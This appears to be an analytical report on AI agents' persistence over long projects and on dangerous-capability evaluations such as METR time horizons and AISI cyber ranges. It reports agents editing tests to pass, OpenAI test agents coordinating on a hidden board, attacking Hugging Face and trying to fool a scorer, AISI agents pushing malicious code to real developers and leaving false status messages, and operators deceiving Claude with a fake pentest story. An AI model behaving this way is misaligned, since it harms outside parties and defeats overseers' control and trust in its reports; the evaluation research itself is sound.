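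The agents had far larger budgets than most tests allow. According to Epoch AI, the original study gave each attempt up to a billion tokens, except on the largest programs, and set no time limit. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens but stops each attempt after seven days, so it would have cut off the 19-day run. It also leaves out the smallest programs, so its scores aren't comparable with the original 56%.

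These runs come closer than the Bun project to testing one agent's persistence. The harness compacted the agent's history whenever it outgrew the context window, and nobody redirected the agent. But the agent still had a lot of help from its environment. Its unfinished program stayed on the computer, and it could use a tool at any time to check which of the visible tests it was failing. If a summary left out how the original program formatted a date, the agent could run the original to find out.

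The models may also have seen the original programs' published code during training, which would give them another way to recover lost details. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to know. It therefore doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, but can't rule out some effect.

### Running a shop

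Running a business is more like the canteen's purchase than a software project, because customers ask for things, suppliers deliver late, and no test suite can check whether a decision was right. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month.

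The agent had to find products, buy them from wholesalers and make a profit, but it lost money. Willison's *Project Vend* lists a notes tool, web search and a way to talk to customers through Slack among its tools. According to The Decoder, employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, and it once had an "identity crisis".

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and gave the agent customer-records software. It reports that weeks with a loss became rare. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of that phase, adds that the agent could now see its stock levels and had two helpers, one of them an agent that acted as chief executive. More of the information about the business was now in proper records instead of the agent's own notes.

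The models, tools and helpers all improved at around the same time as the records, so it's unclear how much the records contributed to the profits. Anthropic says it kept changing the system throughout, without a clean break between the phases. Even with the new records, the agent remained open to manipulation and made legal errors. Stock software can show that four cubes are left, but not whether a customer's claim to have been promised a discount is true, unless somebody recorded the conversation.

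Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of a similar business. In the original 2025 study, all the models had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because an agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up. As in Froger and colleagues' experiments, having the relevant text available was not enough. The models in that study and in Project Vend are now well behind the strongest ones, so neither shows how a current agent would do.

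| Project | Length | Where the state was | What exposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun translation (Sumner) | 11 days | The repository, two shared documents and the engineer in charge | Compiler, tests, reviewing agents and the engineer |
| Rebuilding gotree (Epoch AI) | 14 hours | The agent's code and compacted history; the original program | Visible tests and comparison with the original |
| Project Vend, first phase (Anthropic) | About a month | The agent's notes, messages and the stock itself | Losses, after the sale |
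| Project Vend, second phase (Anthropic) | Longer, in three cities | Customer records and stock software as well as the agent's own history | Records, helper agents and losses |

### Why long projects succeed when memory tests go badly

Designers of memory tests try to ensure that an agent can get the missing fact only from memory. Du and colleagues discarded every question that an agent could answer from the building model alone, and He and colleagues removed the web searches that an agent could complete in a single interaction. This is the right way to isolate memory, but it means that an agent that loses a fact in these tests cannot recover it.

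In a software project, an agent can recover much of what it forgets from the code and tests. The tests also catch many false beliefs. If a summary wrongly lists a feature as finished, the next test run exposes the error, whereas a false note about what a customer wants may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

The ability to run the code helps agents more than the subject of programming does. RealMem includes conversations about software design, in which the assistant has to keep track of decisions without any program to run. The best memory system did especially badly on this topic, one of eleven, with scores well below 0.4. It did much better on mental health support and creative writing. Bian and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict logical consistency that software design requires. In Bun's case, a compiler enforced much of that consistency.

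The contrast has other explanations. The memory tests mostly used older, smaller or cheaper models, while the long software projects used some of the strongest available. Sumner's agents read or wrote nearly 79 billion tokens, far more than in any memory test, though more than nine-tenths of these were repeated readings of text the system had already processed. The Bun project also had an expert supervisor, and companies are more likely to publicise projects that worked. These differences probably account for part of the gap, but they can't explain why, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same agent coped better with compaction in programming than in web research.

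Tests catch only the errors they check for, as the temporary value in Bun shows, and agents can also weaken the tests. When DeepSeek v4 Pro worked through Froger and colleagues' coding problems in sequence, it edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times when it did the problems separately. It tended to make broad changes early and then alter the tests to fit them. Epoch AI guards against this by scoring each program on a separate system with hidden tests, but in an ordinary project the agent may be able to edit the only tests that would have exposed its mistake.

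Checking can also have side effects. An agent can run a test suite a thousand times without changing anything, but asking a supplier to confirm an agreed discount may reopen the negotiation. The side effects are more serious in harmful projects. An intruder who tries a stolen password to see if it still works may trigger an alert, and a fraudster who asks a victim which story they were told last month would raise suspicion. Success at long software projects is therefore better evidence about the parts of a harmful project that an agent can check privately and repeatedly, such as writing a program, than about the parts that depend on what other people remember.

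## What do attacks that ran for several days show?

An attacker can't check progress as freely as a programmer can. Three cases give some evidence of how agents keep going when checking is harder. The first was an espionage campaign, directed by people, that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The other two happened in July 2026, while OpenAI and AISI were testing agents' hacking ability. Some of the agents attacked real organisations or people without being asked to.

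### An espionage campaign with human operators

The espionage campaign, known as GTG-1002, targeted about 30 institutions around the world, according to The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack*. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers did not succeed in every case.

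The human operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude it was testing defences. This false story was part of the project state, and the operators or their software had to supply it again in each new session. Notes that stated the campaign's real purpose might have led the model to refuse. A project that depends on deceiving the model therefore has to carry more information between sessions than one that doesn't.

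Later campaigns also targeted several victims at once. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations by a hacktivist with stolen access keys, by financially motivated individuals and by a state espionage operator. The company concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because AI models can supply the skilled labour and the tools. But the human operators, rather than the model, may have kept track of the victims. Outsiders also have few ways to check such reports, because Anthropic holds the session records.

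### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository.

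*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

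| Date in July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI replaces the repository, erasing the messages on an earlier board |
| 8, evening | An agent starts the main board |
| 9, morning | That agent passes its notes to a successor |
| 10, morning | Another agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
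| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain |

Agents worked out the flags within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would check how the flags were obtained. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, hoping to fool it. Since many agents had the same problem, no single agent had to carry the project for five days. The board held the findings and the tools, and new agents joined as OpenAI started further batches of tests on 10 and 11 July.

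### A successor with a larger budget

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, a second agent introduced itself. It had the same task but a much larger remaining token budget, and it asked for the first agent's full notes and current status. The first agent reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted an encoded file of its findings and current projects, with several messages of explanation.

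The successor read the file and noted that it didn't need to inspect one piece of source code because its predecessor already had. The notes therefore prevented at least one repetition of the kind Chen and colleagues often saw after compaction.

The successor then became one of the board's main organisers. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to its assignments. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, partly because other coordinators became more active, so the project depended less on it even before its run ended.

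This handoff was easier than the usual recovery from a context reset, because the first agent was still running later that day and could answer questions, and both agents had the same task. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, and suggests that similar models working on similar tasks share much of the context without writing it down. A person or a different model might have needed a longer explanation.

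The handoff also let the project continue past the first agent's token budget. A token budget can't limit a project if the agent can pass it to another agent that has tokens left. Other agents tried to pass on their knowledge as their runs were ending.

### Resets, ended runs and unfinished work

The agents ran in containers (isolated computing environments), which sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. These resets also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point. Messages on the board survived, which is apparently why agents began backing up their notes there. One agent noticed messages that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

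The resets came in waves, with an early one late on 9 July and two larger ones around the night of 10 July. METR estimates that the resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, so the resets that the board protected the project against were fairly mild. An agent that lost half an hour of work while hundreds of others kept running was better off than a lone agent that loses its whole context.

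Agents could also answer a request on the board after the agent that posted it had moved on. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that founded the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, because it had found a dataset there that it couldn't open. Another agent took up the search and posted working credentials about a day later. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says this made the credentials available to agents in later evaluations. Later in the attack, one test run recovered a credential from Hugging Face's systems and a separate run reused it.

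The agents also revived a line of work that had lapsed. On 9 July several agents that were near the end of their budgets left small programs running to report to the board after the agents had submitted their answers. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked, which no agent could observe directly because its run ended on submission. The first reports showed only that something had read the flag, and interest faded. The successor read these reports, made the work a priority and assigned new agents to lead it. Their attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July one agent, with technical help from several others, obtained the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

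That result took several agents about two days, and the later agents had to build on what earlier ones had written. It is better evidence of persistence than the number of messages, because agents can send thousands of messages that don't affect what happens the next day.

The agents spent little of the attack waiting for people to respond. On 10 July, some asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. A few received approval, while others heard nothing. Before dawn on 11 July, an agent found a technical way to obtain files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to that method. The attack therefore doesn't show whether they could keep track of a request for a week.

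### When an owner disappears

Agents on the board assigned owners to shared work and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering. An owner could still crash, run out of budget or be busy elsewhere. In one team, an agent that METR calls B was responsible for a file the team had put in shared storage. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond.

A teammate, D, had its own copy. It tested the copy but hesitated to upload it, since only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited before acting in a similar emergency. D announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the upload, went ahead with it. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed not to make changes of its own.

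This replacement worked because the team had a spare copy, a written history and a rule for when another member could take over. D's countdown also gave B a chance to show that it was still there.

Other agents used the same device badly. One announced a more consequential step and went ahead after about 40 seconds, too soon for anyone to object. Another asked for a hold on changes to a shared repository, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. METR doesn't say how often agents successfully replaced absent owners, so the case of B and D shows only that agents could do it.

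Agents also could not always tell who had sent a message. Early on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. METR found agents that checked the signatures before acting, and one that apparently trusted a signed message without checking it.

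### Nearly a quarter of the shared files were damaged

Each entry on the board could hold only a short text, so agents split files into pieces, often hundreds, and other agents had to put them back together. METR identified 5,855 files among those agents had posted by 19 July and could decode 4,489 of them. The other 1,366, or 23%, appeared to be incomplete or corrupted.

The files averaged 179 pieces. If one missing piece ruins a file and pieces fail independently, a failure rate of only 0.15% per piece is enough to damage about 23% of files of that length:

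1 − 0.9985^179 ≈ 0.24.

Long files should then fail more often, and they did. METR's counts give an average of 314 surviving pieces per damaged file and 138 per intact file. However, the losses may not have been independent, because in some cases an agent seems to have stopped or been interrupted before posting the whole file, which would lose many pieces at once.

The project may have lost less than 23% of its information. Some of the files that METR counted as damaged may have been of a type it didn't recognise, and an agent that received a broken file could ask for another copy if the sender was still running. The founder's notes reached the successor intact enough to be useful, and several agents rebuilt and tested tools that others had posted. With hundreds of agents at work, the project could continue despite losses that might have ended an attack by one agent with one set of notes.

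### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process ended their runs, since the agents hadn't discussed any shared deadline. The eleven agents METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

The decline doesn't prove that the attack needed its coordinators. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, and the attack had not produced the information about the scorer that most of them wanted. Hugging Face also cut off the remaining access on 13 July. To measure how much the coordinators mattered, an experimenter would have to stop only them.

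Some agents did carry on. On 13 July, one that METR describes as an important coordinator helped to organise a renewed effort against OpenAI's own software repository, and agents obtained administrator credentials there that day. A new coordinator could thus work through the board about a day after the old ones had gone, though for a different target.

The agents still working on Hugging Face ran into credentials that no longer worked. One agent blamed its errors on an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Its record of its access was accurate, but somebody had since withdrawn that access. Another agent found that a Hugging Face token was invalid and posted this on the board, which could save others from trying it.

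After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages, so at least one working practice outlasted the agents that introduced it. The signatures don't show whether the second group also continued the first group's projects. METR did not investigate the second group because it fell outside the period METR had agreed with OpenAI.

Even the main board revived an earlier practice. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes the next day, and a board developed. The switch to a new repository on 6 July erased the notes, but two days later agents had found a different way to leave messages.

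OpenAI says it trained the internal research model while an unintended board was available. Training changes a model according to how its attempts turn out, so the model could have kept a habit of looking for other agents after every message was gone. In Froger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents lost a useful discovery with each reset. The agents that used the board may instead have reinvented it. METR believes that two of them independently thought of personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. If so, similar agents facing the same inconvenience can reach the same solution without any memory of it.

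### Five days on a false premise

OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night. They had read about ExploitGym in a research paper and concluded that the scorer would examine how they obtained each flag. The founder passed this conclusion on to its successor as fact, and the successor organised several large projects around it.

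Agents corrected some of their other mistakes quickly. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets and no wave came, others soon rejected its theory. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent could only test it by submitting its answer and could not report back afterwards. The belief stayed on the board along with everything else, and each new agent that relied on it gave the others less reason to question it.

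By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, so an evaluator who looked only at results would see failure. METR says it is difficult to tell how much their coordination helped and how much it distracted them. Yet the agents had kept several lines of work going for days and had broken into another company. An agent can be able to continue a project without being able to choose a sensible one, so a dangerous capability assessment would need to record both abilities.

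Forgetting does not explain why the agents broke the rules. The task instructions told them to use only the intended weakness. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined the attack anyway. A reminder would therefore probably have helped less here than in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment.

The agents could also keep to a limit set on the board. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

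### How much the investigators could see

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much to read in the time, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. METR warns that they may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were, and this caveat applies to all the accounts of handoffs and teamwork above.

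METR estimates that the records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. It had to reconstruct the times of most actions, and although tests suggested that the error was usually small, a few times could be wrong by hours. OpenAI removed details about the agents' budgets and how often resets occurred, which would help in judging how much persistence any single agent needed.

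OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions while drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Returning to a conversation

Less than two weeks later, AISI's agents began dealing with people. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks (cyber ranges). AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

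Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the incident is closer to one detailed case than to 19 separate ones. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but it needed approval from the project's maintainers, whom it could not hurry. Willison describes a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report. The agent submitted its code, then emailed the maintainers and tried other approaches.

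Another person warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the agent came back to the discussion and replied. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it then replaced the code with a new version. To do this, the agent had to connect the warning with the code it had submitted earlier and continue from what it had already said. In both July incidents, some agents also tried to hide or misrepresent what they had done.

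Handling a reply during other work is easier than stopping, staying inactive until the reply arrives and then recovering the project from notes. This agent faced only the easier task, because it had other approaches to pursue in the meantime and the whole exchange took a day and a half. The case is therefore better evidence that an agent can handle replies during a long run than that it could sustain a fraud with long gaps between payments.

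According to Willison's description of the technical report, the agent also appears to have wrongly believed that the open-source project was connected to its task. Like the agents on the message board, it put sustained effort into a plan that could not have worked as intended.

Information also passed from one run to another. An agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. Each agent started with an empty context window, but what earlier agents had left on the internet was still there, including accounts that worked like an intruder's lasting access to a network.

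Such messages are only as reliable as the agent that writes them. In the long effort against the open-source project, the agent also left a false message about the status of its code for the next AI agent to read. Any agent that believed this lie would have started with a wrong picture of the project's state.

AISI cautions that it saw few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real. iTnews quotes one agent's reasoning that the website was probably genuine, but that agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first security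 alert on 28 July, so the incident doesn't show how much longer the agents would have continued.

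## How much of this do current dangerous capability evaluations test?

OpenAI gave each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a self-contained exercise in exploiting one piece of software, but the agents kept several projects going for five days. Evaluators learned about this persistence from a test that went wrong, while some evaluations now deliberately give agents many hours of work. These evaluations mostly measure how much difficult work an agent can do in one continuous run, and they cover resets, handoffs, waiting and outside changes much less evenly.

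### How METR arrives at a time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent based on the model then makes six separate attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. METR checks the attempts for cheating and for signs that the token limit was too low. Finally, it fits a curve of the form

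P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, P is the agent's chance of success, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The agent's own running time doesn't appear in this formula, so the horizon doesn't show how long an agent can work alone.

METR's tasks require an agent to keep track of what it has done. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. But every task starts with complete instructions and no history. The human testers also start without prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them with new employees or freelancers rather than staff who already know the project.

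The 50% figure is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor therefore can't treat 50% as the odds that an agent will complete a particular harmful project, which may resemble the tasks it always completes.

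### Twenty-seven hours

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

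A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. A criminal who needs more reliable results would have to choose shorter tasks or make several attempts. If success falls with task length along the curve Hamilton fitted to AI agents, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about four hours or less.

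The 27-hour estimate also depends on how accurately METR has timed people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better suited to tracking the speed of progress than to deciding whether a model has passed a threshold of, say, 20 hours.

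Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for agents, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier for the agents than tasks that take 30 minutes, but above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with human time. It was therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The steady rise supports using human time to measure the difficulty of longer tasks, but a suite with few tasks longer than a day can't show whether the pattern continues for projects of several weeks.

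### Work that a computer cannot mark

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks without checkable answers and found that models are improving on these too, though from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

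Harmful projects include some work that can be checked immediately and some that can't. An intruder learns at once whether a login works, but a fraudster can't test a victim's trust that way and may discover only after two months that the relationship wasn't progressing. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore better evidence about how well an agent would do work like the intruder's than work like the fraudster's.

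Companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than the benchmarks.

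Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The METR-style estimates were converted from a broad index of AI capabilities rather than measured by METR, and OpenAI and Google looked at different work. Still, METR found the same tendency in its own research. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

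An assessor should therefore ask which parts of a threat model resemble METR's tasks. Writing a program to steal data probably resembles them. Deciding over several weeks which of 50 fraud victims deserves more attention is closer to the messy internal work that Naam describes, and a benchmark time horizon could greatly overstate how well an agent would do it.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

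AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a complete harmful project than METR's suite does. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and scores an attempt by how many of 32 steps the agent completes. Each step starts from whatever the agent has achieved so far, unlike in a component test. If the agent forgets a password it found earlier, it has to find it again or do without it.

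Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model was the first to complete both of the ranges AISI had at the time. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

AISI had built a weak path into these earlier ranges for the models to find. Its newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate weak path. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find and use a way through a well-secured company network. AISI spent five months building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design.

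AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the detailed results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
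| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Unlike METR's times, the times in this table measure how long the agents themselves worked. GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days on one attack. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent can't work like this for 42 hours without keeping some record of which ideas it has ruled out. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that current agents can sustain long, continuous work on a harmful task.

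The result is weaker evidence of how well agents handle interruptions. For GPT-6 Astra, the count includes only finished runs. If a technical fault ended the others, leaving them out is reasonable in a test of hacking skill, but recovering from the fault would be part of the task in a test of persistence.

The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In a real company, somebody might have reset a stolen password or disconnected a machine partway through the attack, so that the agent's notes no longer matched the network, as happened to some of the agents at Hugging Face.

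Defenders might not have reacted in time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while intruders in the Sophos cases went undetected for a median of three days. But those intruders were mostly trying to stay hidden. An agent in a network without defenders has no reason to hide, and in a defended network an attack like that could set off alarms within minutes.

GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long as its predecessor. If this trend continues, a continuous test lasting a few hours could soon represent ordinary data theft well, but not espionage that needs months of access.

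### How a token budget can hide an ability

An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, and no one can tell from the score alone whether it could have finished. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied how much this matters. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on programming, mathematics, medicine and general academic questions. They also used AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking exercises and The Last Ones, which AISI had obtained with a partly different set of models.

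The researchers changed the usual test procedure in three ways. They raised the token budgets to between 5 and 30 million per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. They compacted the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens. They also let the agent submit up to 999 answers, with a second model stopping any attempt in which the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The hacking tests followed a very similar procedure with larger budgets of 50 million tokens for each short exercise and 100 million for The Last Ones.

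AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how a larger token budget affects hacking ability. AISI defines a model's horizon on its short exercises as the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI's 14 hours can't be compared directly with METR's 27 hours, because METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate and covers mostly software work.

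Agents solved about 8% of the hacking exercises only after using more than 10 million tokens. An evaluator who set a lower limit would have recorded that the models could not solve them. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An evaluator who kept the 2.5 million limit would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

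On HealthBench, however, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI finds the largest gains from more tokens where agents can check their own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, and suspects that gains are smaller where feedback is absent, late or unreliable. In a project that lasts weeks, feedback is often late. The supplier may take a week to answer the question about the canteen's drain, and the agent can't work out the answer by reasoning longer on day 5.

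### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI compared the human time for 78 of its hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. The relationship is roughly

tokens = c × t^a,

where t is the human time, c is a constant, and a lies between 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

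Suppose a one-hour hacking task needs at least 2 million tokens, an invented but realistic figure. The formula then gives the following minimum budgets.

| Human time | Tokens if a = 0.7 | Tokens if a = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million |
| 20 hours | 16 million | 40 million |
| 160 hours, or about a month's work | 70 million | 320 million |

Models needed 30 million tokens for The Last Ones, which is within the range for a 20-hour task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, an agent would have enough to finish the one-hour task but almost no chance of finishing the others, however capable it was.

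AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. That increase is steeper than AISI's formula gives, since a 40-hour week contains only 40 times as much work as an hour. The rule is best read as a rough guide. Token use also varies widely between tasks, and its relationship to task length may change as models come to use fewer tokens.

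The formula covers only working time, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits. An evaluator can therefore afford a test with long waits more easily than one with long work. A token limit also does little to restrain a slow fraud, in which the agent might send a few messages a day.

### Resets inside long runs

AISI's larger budgets also matter for persistence because long attempts go through many context resets. Suppose an agent's history grows by 2,000 tokens at every step, as in the dishwasher purchase, and each summary is 10,000 tokens long. The history then takes 60 steps to grow from the summary back to 130,000 tokens. Because the harness resends the history at every step, the agent processes a little over 4 million tokens over those 60 steps. An attempt that used the full 100 million tokens allowed on The Last Ones would go through more than 20 compactions.

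Agents that complete The Last Ones late in such an attempt have therefore kept the attack going through repeated resets. Their files and any access they had gained survived each reset, so they had help from their environment, as the agents in the Bun translation did.

McFadyen and colleagues introduced compaction together with larger budgets and repeated submissions, because they wanted to see how far simple methods could take the models. They did not try to measure how much each compaction hurts performance. To separate that effect from the benefit of more tokens, an evaluator would have to run the same attack with the same budget but different amounts of compaction. Even then, the result would apply only to planned resets, not to crashes.

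Agents in the hacking tests also received feedback on whether they had succeeded, so an agent that wrongly believed after a reset that it had finished could find out and carry on. This feedback may be realistic for stealing a particular file, since an intruder can see whether the file has arrived, but many projects have no such signal.

### One long run or many fresh starts?

An agent's ability to continue a project would matter less if it could do equally well by starting again many times. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares continuing with starting again as ways to use tokens, on four benchmarks where solutions can be better or worse rather than just right or wrong. It has the same agent compete against itself with different token budgets and scores the results with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players.

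Suppose two sides each submit their best attempt, and one makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other. That side is ten times as likely to have the better submission, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Continuing a single long run is therefore better than starting a fresh session only while the run gains more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The four agent systems gained more than this at first, but as budgets rose towards 100 million tokens, all four fell below that rate, and a fresh session became the better use of additional tokens.

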